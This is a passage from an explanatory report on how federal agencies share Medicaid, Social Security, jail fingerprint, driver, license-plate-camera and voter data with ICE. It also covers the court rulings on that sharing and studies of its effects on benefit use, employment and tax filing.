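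The agencies could have avoided some of this by keeping the data at CMS. Under the login system in the July 2025 agreement, CMS could in principle have recorded every search and cut off access when a court ordered it to. But that system also opened everyone's records to ICE. In a safer arrangement, ICE would submit the names of people with final removal orders, and CMS would return only the permitted fields and log each answer. The agencies would still need a way to catch false matches and people whose status had changed.

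### Who the injunction protects after September 2026

While these errors were coming out, the government asked Chhabria for wider access, to data on potentially all immigrants without citizenship, a green card or some other permanent status. The state attorneys general replied that an agency that could not identify the Medicaid records it already had should not get more.

The request was close to what ICE had asked CMS for in 2025, before the December order. ICE had defined its targets as people not *permanently* residing in the country under color of law, but Chhabria's order protects anyone *lawfully* residing there. A foreign student with a valid visa, for example, is a lawful resident but not a permanent one.

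Chhabria ruled on September 3, 2026 that ICE may not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He did not settle whether ICE may have data on people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to nationals of countries in crisis, or people in the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals program (DACA), which shields some immigrants who came as children. But he was skeptical, saying, "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context." Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how the injunction should apply to DACA recipients and ordered the two sides to agree on its scope.

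In the 22 states, ICE cannot get data on citizens, green card holders or people with valid visas. It may eventually get the five basic fields for people with no lawful status. Whether it can get data on DACA recipients, people with Temporary Protected Status and people granted withholding of removal depends on an agreement that does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. It is also unclear whether the May pause has ended.

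The injunction doesn't apply in the rest of the country, where CMS can share data under its own notice. CMS promises in that notice to send only the minimum required, but ICE has reserved the right to ask for more in particular cases. CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026) therefore tells patients that what the government can share depends on their state.

### Social Security's monthly exchange with ICE

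ICE has a broader arrangement with the Social Security Administration (SSA), and no comparable court order limits it. The arrangement began with a smaller transfer, when the SSA agreed in February 2025 to give DHS the last known addresses of 98,000 people, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. DHS had also sought SSA data during Trump's first term, but privacy objections stopped that effort.

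A letter from the Social Security Administration (2025) to ICE, dated August 27, made the exchange regular. ICE expected to submit a file each month on about 50,000 people, or roughly 600,000 a year, listing each person's name, Social Security number, alien registration number, date of birth and, if available, address. The SSA agreed to return identity and location information. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Admin Gives ICE Access to Health Records, Facial Recognition*, the returned information includes banking and contact details. The article describes 50,000 as the monthly maximum.

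Because ICE supplies a Social Security number, the exchange mostly reaches people who have dealt with the government lawfully at some point. Foreign students and others with permission to work can get a number and keep it after that permission runs out. The number doesn't show whether someone still has legal status, so the result depends on how accurate ICE's list is.

The legal basis is the same two laws that Chhabria considered in the Medicaid case, the 1952 provision and the exception in the Social Security Act. Unlike with tax records, ICE doesn't have to cite a criminal investigation or supply an address. Chhabria's reasoning about these laws helps the SSA, although it doesn't bind other judges. His reasoning gives less support for sharing bank details. The 1952 provision covers information on a person's "identity and location", and a bank account number is neither, though it could lead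 investigators to both. Chhabria left bank details out of the fields he allowed CMS to share.

No court appears to have ruled on the monthly exchange. The best-known Social Security case is about access to the agency's records by DOGE, the cost-cutting body. A public employees' union and others filed it in February 2025, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court let that access continue while the case went on.

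Some sharing may also take place outside any written agreement. Employees of the Social Security Administration are supposed to forward requests from DHS to the agency's privacy office, according to its staff manual (2025). But Reader Supported News' *Social Security Workers Are Being Told to Hand Over Appointment Details*, a WIRED report from February 2026, found that managers at some offices had told workers to give ICE people's appointment details. An appointment is more useful to an arrest team than an address because it shows where and when a person will appear. Noncitizens have to come in for eligibility reviews, and a parent without legal status may have to accompany a citizen child. The instruction was verbal, so there may be no document to request. Neither agency answered WIRED's questions.

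### What the states could find out and others couldn't

People outside the lawsuit had already asked for much of the same information about Medicaid. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and 404 Media sued DHS for the text of the July 2025 agreement after their freedom-of-information requests failed. They got it in January 2026, when a government lawyer pointed out that it had become public in the states' case. The National Health Law Program's *Complaint* (2026) describes February requests to CMS and its parent department for records on the scope of the sharing and the number of people affected. Seven weeks later neither had produced any records, although CMS had agreed to expedite most of the requests. Even without such delays, which are common, the requests would probably not have uncovered the Teams chat or the leftover copies, because a requester has to describe the records it wants and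 nobody outside the government knew that these existed.

It helped the states to have a judge who could demand answers and an order to check those answers against. They could also show standing, meaning a concrete injury that gives a party the right to sue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* describes their evidence, which included sworn statements from Medicaid officials about people leaving the program and unpaid hospital bills. An individual patient would have more trouble, because CMS doesn't tell people that it has sent their records to ICE.

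Whether a court stops the sharing can also depend on evidence of harm. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to block a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

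A successful lawsuit may protect only the parties that brought it. Chhabria noted in August 2025 that the states could presumably have asked him to suspend the whole policy, but had sought protection only for their own data. The injunction does not cover the other 28 states and the District of Columbia, whose enrollees were in the first batch of data CMS sent to DHS.

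## Exchanges with states and local police: search logs and error checks

The Medicaid injunction limits what one federal agency may send another, but ICE also uses data held by states and cities. It gets fingerprints from local jails, address records from driver's license offices and vehicle sightings from police cameras. Data also moves in the other direction when states ask USCIS whether people on their voter rolls are citizens. Outsiders can check parts of both exchanges using logs of police camera searches and what county officials found when they looked into voters DHS had flagged.

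### Jail fingerprints under Secure Communities

When police book someone into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, usually through a state bureau, to check for a criminal record. Under Secure Communities, a program DHS began in 2008, the FBI automatically sends those prints to IDENT. If they match, ICE staff review the person's immigration records and alert a local ICE office, which can issue a detainer. A detainer asks the jail to hold someone for up to 48 hours past their normal release so that ICE can pick them up.

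The check takes place at booking, so it also covers people who are never charged. A match doesn't prove that ICE can deport someone, because IDENT contains the fingerprints of many naturalized citizens. A person who crossed the border unnoticed may not be in the database, so the lack of a match doesn't prove citizenship.

Illinois, New York and Massachusetts tried to leave the program in 2011. DHS answered that it didn't need their consent because the exchange is between two federal agencies. A state could stop the exchange only if it stopped sending fingerprints to the FBI, and its police would then lose the criminal record check. States have more control over detainers. A federal appeals court held in *Galarza v. Szalczyk* (2014) that these are requests rather than orders. Some states forbid their jails to hold people on a detainer alone, but ICE still learns of the arrest. Because DHS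 extended the program county by county until 2013, economists could later study its effects by comparing counties that had it with counties that didn't yet.

### Driver records and Nlets

Nlets is a state-owned nonprofit network that connects police computers across the country. An officer who stops a car from another state uses Nlets to request the driver's license and registration records. ICE can query a name or a plate in the same way and get an address. The state's computer normally answers automatically, so nobody at the motor vehicle department considers whether the request is proper.

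Gibbons-Shapiro reports that ICE's data-sharing network has carried hundreds of thousands of "bulk searches" of driver and vehicle records. An ordinary Nlets query concerns one person or vehicle, so at least some of these were probably separate lookups rather than copies of whole databases. The records are especially useful to ICE in the 19 states that license drivers regardless of immigration status, because immigrants without legal status there had to give the state an address to drive legally.

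California bars users of its police telecommunications system from using the information for immigration enforcement against people without a criminal history, according to Gibbons-Shapiro. That rule only works if users are honest about their purpose. A state can instead program its system to reject ICE's queries, which is harder to evade but may also obstruct ICE's criminal investigations.

Some states also run their own driver databases that federal agents can search. In July 2025 a reporter at the Seattle station King 5 found that ICE and other federal agencies had searched Washington state's database thousands of times, leading to immigration arrests, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Users could enter an address and see every licensed driver who lived there. The state later suspended 14 federal agencies' accounts because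 the agencies had not certified that they followed its rules on permitted use. It might restore access if they file the paperwork, and the suspensions alone do not block queries through Nlets.

### How license plate networks share data

A license plate reader photographs each passing car, and software turns the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. ICE can use driver records to find out who owns a car and plate reader data to see where it was last night. Flock Safety, which dominates the market, has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Its customers can also search by a car's color, roof rack or bumper stickers, or get an alert when a car on a watchlist passes.

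Each police department chooses who may search its cameras. It can approve particular agencies, or open its network to all agencies within a set distance, in the state or in the country. Wide sharing helps when a stolen car crosses a county line, but it also lets one officer search thousands of networks at once. The police department in Renton, near Seattle, listed only 91 organizations as sharing their networks with it, but its logs recorded searches of up to 6,511 networks.

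Users have to type a reason for every search, which Flock saves in a log with their name, the date and the plate. In May 2025, 404 Media used these entries to show that local police around the country had been searching Flock's cameras for ICE. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights then requested records from 48 agencies in its state and received them from 35. It found three kinds of access during 2025:

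| Kind of access | How it works | What the center found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A local agency shares its network with Border Patrol, which is part of CBP | At least 8 local agencies did this |
| Without explicit permission | Border Patrol searches a network whose owner has not listed it as an approved user | At least 10 police departments |
| Indirect | A local officer runs a search for a federal agency | Two searches marked "ICE" by a Yakima County user, and thousands of immigration-related searches by agencies across the country |

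Border Patrol searches appear in the logs of 17 agencies, one fewer than the sum of 8 and 10. The 17 exclude two agencies that shared directly but did not release their logs, and include Yakima County, which released its log but not its sharing list.

Border Patrol ran thousands of searches between May 9 and August 24, 2025, but adding up every agency's log would overcount them because a search appears in the log of each network it covers. The two Yakima searches covered 89 networks, and the center found them in the logs of at least ten other agencies.

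It is unclear why Border Patrol could search the networks of departments that had not approved it. Flock's settings include a checkbox that opens a network to agencies nationwide, and the records did not show whether the ten departments had checked it. Police in Syracuse, New York, reportedly had checked it, so some departments may have agreed to the sharing without understanding it.

A department couldn't reliably tell from its sharing list who was searching its cameras. Renton's and Prosser's lists included no federal or out-of-state agencies, yet Border Patrol searched both networks. Only three agencies' logs showed neither Border Patrol searches nor immigration searches by other police. The center suggests that these agencies avoided such searches by sharing only within Washington state. That may be right for Olympia and Mount Vernon, but the center's table shows that the third, Kittitas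 County, shared with agencies outside the state. The county's log also covered just one month.

### What a typed search reason can prove

The center concludes that the Yakima searches almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working Act, which restricts local help with civil immigration enforcement. They probably did, but the word "ICE" in a search log doesn't prove it, because ICE's HSI branch investigates crimes such as child exploitation and smuggling. Kent police entries such as "HSI assist" are even more ambiguous, although the center reports that HSI had diverted most of its investigators to deportation work by then.

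Other entries are too vague to show the purpose of a search. Border Patrol users typed "investigation" or "targeting", which could refer to a drug case or a civil arrest. The logs also record what users searched for but not what they found, so they can't show whether a search led to an arrest. To find out, an investigator would have to follow the case number to ICE's file or find the original request, which may be in an email. The blog DivestSPD reported that HSI agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 asking for Flock searches, and that officers from several departments ran them.

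A count of keywords will therefore miss immigration searches logged with vague reasons and include some criminal cases. It may also become less reliable over time, because officers who know that reporters search the logs for "ICE" have an incentive to type something else. A drop in such entries wouldn't prove that police had stopped helping ICE.

### The Illinois audit and the replies from Flock and police

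Illinois passed a law in 2023 that bars sharing license plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or people's immigration status, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began an audit in June 2025, after a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman and logged her abortion as the reason.

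In August, Giannoulias announced that Flock had broken state law by letting CBP search Illinois cameras, Capitol News Illinois reported. His office had sampled 12 local agencies. The office said Flock lacked proper safeguards and was running a pilot program with CBP that the company's leadership didn't know about, according to the Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025).

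This finding came from a state official, not a court. *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* points out that Giannoulias didn't say CBP was looking for immigration information. That leaves a gap in his finding, because the 2023 law depends on the purpose of the search. Illinois may have a stronger argument under another rule, which the Washington researchers describe. It requires out-of-state agencies to first promise in writing not to use the data to enforce other states' abortion or immigration laws. If this rule covers federal agencies, CBP's access could be unlawful whatever it was looking for.

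Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in June that sharing was "a local decision". After the August discoveries, the company admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and had given out inaccurate information by mistake. It paused its pilots with CBP and HSI nationwide, put federal agencies in a separate category, and excluded them from statewide and nationwide searches. These changes should prevent a department from accidentally sharing with Border Patrol, but they don't stop a local officer from running a search as a favor to ICE.

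Langley also said that departments could use the logs to check who was searching their cameras, but some had never done so. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had not run either kind of audit, and five other cities refused to release logs, saying their staff had not reviewed them. Police in Lynnwood, where outside agencies had run immigration searches, said the breach surprised them and blamed poor communication by Flock, according to local coverage collected by DeFlock Lynnwood, a campaign site. Flock did explain itself poorly, but a routine check of the log would have shown the searches.

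California bars police from sharing plate data across state lines, and Virginia limits its use to certain criminal matters. Research cited by the Washington center suggests that agencies regularly violate these laws and the Illinois one. The laws are hard to enforce because the department that shares the data may not know why an officer elsewhere wants it. A state can discipline its own police but has little power over officers in other states. Turning off out-of-state access is more reliable, though local officers can still pass on what they find. Austin, Evanston and other cities have canceled or suspended their Flock contracts.

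### How SAVE came to check voter rolls

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), the USCIS system for checking benefit applicants' immigration status, dates from 1986 and originally used records from DHS and the Justice and State Departments. In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to help states check voters' citizenship, and two months later DHS launched a version that added Social Security records and bulk searches. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how it works:

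1. A state uploads voters' names, birth dates, and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE forwards them to the SSA, which looks for matching records. It returns each person's full name, birth date, full Social Security number and citizenship status to DHS.
3. SAVE tells the state that the person is a citizen or asks for more information.
4. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

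Social Security records are a poor guide to current citizenship. The SSA generally records a person's status when they apply for a number, which for many immigrants is years before they naturalize. For example, a woman might get a number with her first work permit in 2005 and become a citizen in 2018. USCIS would have a record of her naturalization, but the SSA might still list her as a noncitizen if nobody updated its file. SAVE could correct the error by finding her immigration file, but that file may be under a maiden name or lack her Social Security number. People who became citizens automatically as children, when a parent naturalized, are even harder to identify because some never applied for a certificate.

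DHS made these errors more likely by putting SAVE into use too soon. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that it did so while still adding data and before the tool could find voters' most recent citizenship status. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that critics objected that DHS had given no public notice of the overhaul and had not been open about the tool's accuracy.

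### What happened when counties checked

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE in 2025 and sent its counties a list of 2,724 potential noncitizens. Counties wrote to those voters for proof of citizenship and canceled the registrations of people who didn't answer within 30 days.

The state had not first compared the list with its own driver's license records, although the license office keeps copies of documents such as passports. Travis County, which includes Austin, asked for that check. Votebeat (2026) reported that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. Texas requested a statewide comparison in May 2026, and that summer it told counties to reinstate citizens whose registrations they had canceled, according to Votebeat and The Texas Tribune.

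*Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Texas had confirmed that 578 of the flagged voters, or 21% of the list, were citizens. The state also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to its attorney general. If those came from the same list, about 2,000 people remain in neither group. Some are noncitizens, and others may be citizens who moved or ignored the letter, so 21% is a minimum error rate. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) says a December 2026 report on the program found a similar share, 22%.

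Some of the correct flags resulted from official mistakes, not fraud. Jane Nelson, then Texas's secretary of state, wrote to USCIS in April that clerks had registered people who had said on the form that they were not citizens. Votebeat's *Texas secretary of state raised concerns about the federal tool* (2026) reports that Nelson called SAVE "a critically important data set" but asked USCIS to tell Texas if it later confirmed that any flagged person was a citizen. USCIS had not replied by mid-July.

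Smaller checks in other states found a similar mixture. In Charlotte County, Florida, SAVE flagged 15 of 176,000 names, according to PolitiFact. Officials had registered three by mistake, and two others had already sent in naturalization papers. In Georgia, DHS claimed in July 2026 to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters. Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the rolls.

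The government emphasizes how few people SAVE flags. Solicitor General D. John Sauer told the Supreme Court that the new version of SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). If 22% of those flags are wrong, SAVE has mislabeled about 6,300 citizens, or roughly one voter in 10,000. That would compare well with E-Verify, the USCIS system for checking new employees, which wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000, according to The Washington Times (2026).

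Both figures can be accurate, because nearly all voters are citizens and most were born in the United States, a group SAVE has little trouble with. The mistakes fall mainly on naturalized citizens. In a hypothetical state with 10 million voters, 500,000 of them naturalized, 1,000 false flags would affect one voter in 10,000 but as many as one naturalized voter in 500. The most useful figure for an election office is that about one flag in five is wrong. This supports the December report's view that SAVE is flawed but useful as an initial screen (the report is also covered in Nissenbaum 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*). An office that cancels a registration because a letter went unanswered is using SAVE as more than an initial screen.

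### From voter rolls to ICE investigators

A flag can have consequences beyond voting. By January 2026, DHS had checked 49.5 million registrations and referred about 10,000 cases to investigators, according to figures a USCIS spokesman gave The New York Times. HSI, which leads this work, also ran its own searches. It compared immigration databases with states' public voter lists, which omit the most confidential information, such as Social Security numbers. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reported that HSI insiders had warned this would produce mismatches and inflated results.

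HSI's searches helped generate tens of thousands of leads. But between January 2025 and May 2026, investigators referred fewer than 150 alleged noncitizen voters for prosecution, and prosecutors charged 41 people with illegal voting or other election crimes. In Minnesota, agents subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one. DHS didn't explain the low numbers to Fifield but defended comparing voter rolls with its records of "known illegal aliens" as an "easy step to secure our elections".

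The low number of charges doesn't by itself show how many leads were false. Cases take time, and a noncitizen who registered by mistake and never voted may not have committed a crime. But DHS's larger claims look doubtful. In July 2026 it said it had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states, nearly nine times as many as SAVE had flagged in 26 states, but it didn't explain how it had found them.

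Criminal charges also don't measure the full effect on immigrants. Unlawful voting or a false claim to citizenship can make a noncitizen deportable without a conviction, and the prosecution figures don't show how many flagged people ICE arrested on immigration grounds. DHS has collected far more data than the prosecutions seem to require. It obtained tens of millions of unspecified records in its search for voter fraud, according to internal reports described in News From The States' *Documents show DHS probed nonprofits, obtained millions of records* (2026).

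### The Supreme Court's order and state limits on sharing

In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded SAVE, finding that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. In July, another judge ordered DHS to restore it for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement. The D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. On September 25, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling over three dissents, so DHS can run the expanded system while the appeal continues.

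The majority accepted that the organizations challenging SAVE could probably sue, because at least one of their members, a voter in Louisiana, is a naturalized citizen whose Social Security record is out of date. But it held that the privacy claims would probably fail under section 1373, a 1996 immigration law that bars any government entity or official from restricting the exchange of citizenship or immigration information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority reasoned that officials would otherwise have to break either this law or the privacy statutes.

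Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that section 1373 stops officials from imposing restrictions, but a privacy statute is a restriction imposed by Congress. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because somebody has to invoke the statute to refuse a request. Jackson also argued that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government (Knutson, 2026, *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*).

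Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. This ban limited what they could do with SAVE before the November midterms, but it no longer prevents them from acting on bulk results. The Justice Department describes SAVE as voluntary, though Knutson reports that DHS has tried to make disaster and anti-terrorism grants depend on using it.

The order could also affect states that limit sharing with ICE, because section 1373 overrides state and local law as well. But the section covers only information about citizenship or immigration status, so the ruling gives ICE no clear right to a driver's address or a car's location. The same reasoning should leave the tax code's protection of addresses in place. States also have a constitutional defense that federal agencies lack. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't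 dictate what laws a state legislature may pass, and lower courts have since relied on that decision to question whether section 1373 can bind states.

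## Effects on people and on enforcement: statistical studies and surveys

The best evidence on the benefits and harms of data sharing comes from studies of Secure Communities, the program that sends fingerprints from local jails to DHS. The program is older and narrower than most of the exchanges ICE now uses, but DHS introduced it gradually enough for researchers to measure its effects. Studies covering 2025 and 2026 are closer to current policy but harder to interpret, because so much else changed at the same time.

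### Secure Communities as a natural experiment

Counties joined the program between 2008 and 2013, during and after the Great Recession, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the program's effects with those of mass unemployment. Researchers instead compared changes in counties that had joined with changes over the same period in counties that hadn't joined yet, a method called difference-in-differences. It works if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the program.

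The order in which DHS added counties depended on how close each one was to an ICE office and how quickly officials could set up the technology, according to Brookings' *The labor market impact of deportations*, a commentary by the economist Chloe East. In *The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement*, East, Hines and colleagues (2020) report that the earliest start dates were related to a county's Hispanic population, its distance from the Mexican border and whether its police already had a 287(g) agreement, but not to its economy or crime rate. DHS later added counties in large batches, which made the timing more random, and East and her colleagues got similar results when they left out the early counties.

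### Deportations and crime

By 2014, the program had led to over 43 million fingerprint submissions, 2.2 million matches and more than 380,000 deportations, according to *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018). About 5% of submissions produced a match, and ICE deported roughly one person for every six matches. ICE would have found some of these people anyway, because its agents already interviewed people in jails. But deportation rates rose sharply as counties joined, especially in counties with many immigrants without legal status, so fingerprint sharing helped ICE deport more people.

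Secure Communities doesn't seem to have reduced crime. In *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?*, Miles and Cox (2014) compared crime rates as the program spread and found no observable effect on the overall rate. They also used monthly counts of the people detained in each county to estimate how crime responded to the number of immigrants in custody. Later research also found no reduction in violent or property crime, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a meaningful one.

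One likely reason is that most of the people the program deported had no violent convictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impact of Immigration Enforcement on Labor Markets* (2026) reports that 19% of those deported had convictions for violent crimes, 61% had only nonviolent convictions and about 21% had none. Local police had already arrested all of them, and courts could imprison the dangerous ones without ICE's help. Unreported crime probably can't explain the result, because if immigrants had become afraid to call the police, recorded crime would have fallen even without a real improvement. Some deportations may still have prevented serious crimes, but too few to show up in the overall crime rate.

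### Citizens who stopped using food aid

Alsan and Yang studied whether the program discouraged Hispanic citizens, whom ICE can't deport, from using public benefits. They looked at households headed by citizens without a high school diploma and added a second comparison with non-Hispanic households in the same places.

For example, suppose food stamp use among Hispanic households rises by 1 percentage point in counties that have joined and by 4 points in counties that haven't, a difference of −3 points. If the difference for non-Hispanic households is −1 point, something that affected both groups, such as a new factory, probably explains 1 point of the difference for Hispanic households. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of the program.

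In the 2019 revision of their paper, Alsan and Yang found that the program reduced food stamp use among these Hispanic households by 2.1 percentage points, or 10%, from a starting level of 21%. Use of Supplemental Security Income, which pays cash to poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or 30%.

The size of the food stamp effect is uncertain. In their 2018 draft, Alsan and Yang estimated a 10% decline from one national survey and a 34% decline from another. In the journal version, they still found significant declines in two large federal programs.

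The 2018 draft also estimates, in a widely quoted result, that sign-ups under the Affordable Care Act among eligible Hispanics would have been 22% higher without Secure Communities. This evidence is weaker because every county had joined the program by the time the insurance marketplaces opened. The researchers instead compared places where ICE had issued many detainers with places where it had issued few. To separate the effect of enforcement from other local differences, they predicted detainers partly from where immigrants had settled 30 years earlier. The 2019 revision covers Supplemental Security Income instead of health insurance.

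Critics have questioned whether fear caused the declines. "It might be fewer people," Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, said in Route Fifty's *Why Crackdown Fears May Keep Legal Immigrants From Food Stamps* (2018), adding that the government doesn't deport anyone for receiving food stamps. But the food stamp estimate measures the share of households enrolled, which doesn't fall just because people move away. It could fall if the households most likely to enroll left, but Alsan and Yang tested for such changes and rejected that explanation.

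Several other results suggest that fear caused the declines. The program had almost no detectable effect in sanctuary cities, where local authorities didn't consistently honor ICE's detainers. The declines were larger where more households included both citizens and noncitizens, and smaller where more Hispanic residents were Puerto Rican or Cuban, groups that faced little or no risk of deportation. Households that had used the benefits before also cut back, so not knowing how to apply can't be the main reason.

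Enforcement can also increase benefit use by making families poorer. Alsan and Yang cite research by Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues, who found that unauthorized parents became more likely to claim food stamps for their American children as enforcement increased. This is consistent with the result for citizens, since those parents may have needed the food too badly to stay away. Total enrollment could therefore remain stable even as both need and fear increased.

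Secure Communities shared fingerprints with ICE, not food stamp records. The citizens who avoided food stamps because of it probably didn't know which agencies shared data or didn't trust them to keep records separate.

### Effects on employment

In their 2020 draft, East and her colleagues estimated that the program also reduced the number of likely undocumented men with jobs by 7% relative to the local population. Surveys don't record legal status, so the researchers instead counted noncitizen men with no more than a high school education. The 7% drop includes men whom ICE deported, men who moved away, and men who stayed but stopped working.

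The employment rate of citizens fell by 0.71%, or 0.84% for men, although citizens should have gained if they and immigrants competed for the same jobs. These changes are small, since if 75 of every 100 citizens had jobs, a 0.71% decline would leave about 74.5. In the version published in 2023, East and colleagues again found that employment of US-born people fell, as did their hourly wages. They attribute the declines to the fact that many citizens do jobs that depend on immigrant labor. For example, a builder who can't find enough laborers also needs fewer site managers.

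Brookings carries East's broader claim that research "consistently points to deportations hurting the U.S. labor market". The Congressional Research Service reviewed seven studies of Secure Communities and 287(g) agreements and found a more mixed picture. They generally show lower employment for US-born people in higher-wage work, but they disagree about employment in low-wage work, where pay tended to rise. For example:

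- Bohn and Santillana (2017) found no overall effect on jobs or wages in 55 counties with 287(g) agreements. In services such as landscaping and cleaning, employment was 7–10% lower and wages were 3–4% higher.
- Howard, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that more US-born people took lower-skilled construction jobs after Secure Communities began, though not enough to replace the immigrants who left. Employment of US-born people in higher-skilled construction jobs fell.
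- Kreider and Werner (2025) found that the program reduced the home care workforce by 7.5%, with no increase in US-born care workers in the areas affected.

Some citizens, mainly those in the lowest-paid jobs, therefore probably gained from deportations. The evidence that citizens as a whole gained is much weaker.

### The arrest surges of 2025

*Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) applies a similar method to the current administration. Arrests rose everywhere in 2025, but in some areas they jumped by about 50 per 100,000 noncitizens within a month. Cox and East compared those areas with ones where arrests rose more gradually.

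Monthly arrests in the surge areas rose by 114% of their earlier level, relative to the other areas. Employment then fell by 4% among likely undocumented immigrants who remained in the country and worked in farming, construction, manufacturing or wholesale. It fell by 5% among the men in this group, with no clear effect among the women. Employment also fell by 1.3% among US-born men in these industries with no more than a high school education. The areas had followed similar trends before the surges, and a test using the same areas in 2017 found no such effects.

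Cox and East calculate that about six likely undocumented men stopped working for every arrest of a man. The earlier research on Secure Communities found 2.3 workers for each person detained. Cox and East attribute the difference to less selective enforcement, but it may be smaller than it looks, because their arrest data cover only ICE's deportation branch and omit arrests CBP made inside the country. Counting those arrests would lower the number of people who stopped working per arrest. But immigrants who are afraid of ICE may stop answering government surveys, which would hide some of the effect.

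Cox and East measured this change but can't say how much of it came from data sharing. A worker may stay home because of a raid seen on television, an address shared by Medicaid or a face scan at a bus stop. The Congressional Research Service notes that other federal policies and new technologies may also have affected jobs in 2025 and 2026.

### What people say they avoid

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their reasons, but the answers may not match what people do. In a 2017 survey of Los Angeles County that Alsan and Yang cite, 37% of residents worried that they, a friend or a relative could face deportation. Of those, 80% thought that enrolling in a government health, education or housing program would increase the risk. Alsan and Yang also cite an experiment by Pedraza and Osorio, which shows that an interviewer's mention of immigration can be enough to make Latino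 respondents say they are less willing to use public services.

Many immigrant families avoided benefit programs before the 2025 agreements. In *Mixed Status Families and Immigrant Families with Children Continued Avoiding Safety Net* (2024), 23.6% of adults in families with mixed immigration status reported that their family had avoided these programs in 2023 because of concerns about green cards. Under the public charge rule, the government can refuse a green card to someone it considers likely to depend on public support. The share was 11.5% in families of green card holders and citizens, and 6.6% in immigrant families made up entirely of citizens, though the rule didn't directly affect either group. A survey taken after the Medicaid transfers would have to find higher rates than these to show that the transfers increased avoidance.

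By summer 2025, 43% of immigrants were worried that they or someone they knew could be deported, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Cox and East cite. That worry doesn't show that anyone skipped a doctor's appointment. Enrollment records would be better evidence, and state officials testified in the Medicaid case that people were leaving the program. But the 2025 law that removed many lawful immigrants from regular Medicaid in October 2026 will make later enrollment totals hard to interpret, because researchers would need to separate people who lost eligibility from those who left while still eligible.

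### Tax filing and lost revenue

Forecasts of lost tax revenue start from what unauthorized immigrants now pay, an estimated total of nearly $100 billion in 2022. Only part of that is at risk if people stop filing returns. Employers would still withhold payroll taxes from workers on their books, and shops would still collect sales tax. A basic forecast is therefore:

lost revenue = taxes that depend on people filing × share of those taxes that people stop paying

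Suppose, for illustration, that $40 billion of the $100 billion depends on filing. If people stopped paying 10% of it, governments would lose $4 billion a year, and at 30% they would lose $12 billion. Neither the amount that depends on filing nor the share people would stop paying is easy to measure. Governments could lose more if workers moved to cash jobs, because employers would then stop withholding payroll taxes.

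Alsan and Yang cite research by Cascio and Lewis (2019), who found that immigrants filed more tax returns after an amnesty gave them legal status. Legal status can reduce the fear of disclosure, but it can also bring better jobs and access to tax credits, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of fear. It also doesn't measure how many people stopped filing after the IRS signed its agreement with ICE in April 2025.

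A fall in tax returns from people without Social Security numbers would be stronger evidence than a forecast, but some of those people will have left the country or lost their jobs. To account for this, the IRS could look only at those who still had wages reported by an employer and check whether a smaller share of them filed than in earlier years. Court orders against further sharing may not get people to file again if they never hear about the orders or don't trust them.

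### US citizens held by immigration agents

The government doesn't track how often immigration agents detain citizens, so ProPublica (2025) made its own count and found more than 170 cases during the first nine months of the second Trump administration. Its reporters searched social media in English and Spanish, lawsuits, court records and local news, and interviewed dozens of people.

The count covers citizens held against their will for any length of time during raids or protests. ProPublica later explained that it includes people whom agents handcuffed, held at gunpoint or simply prevented from leaving. About two dozen said agents had held them for more than a day without letting them phone a lawyer or relative. A few weeks after the report, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that "no American citizens have been arrested or detained". The individual cases contradict that, and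 in a later investigation Senate Democrats interviewed nearly two dozen citizens who described being detained.

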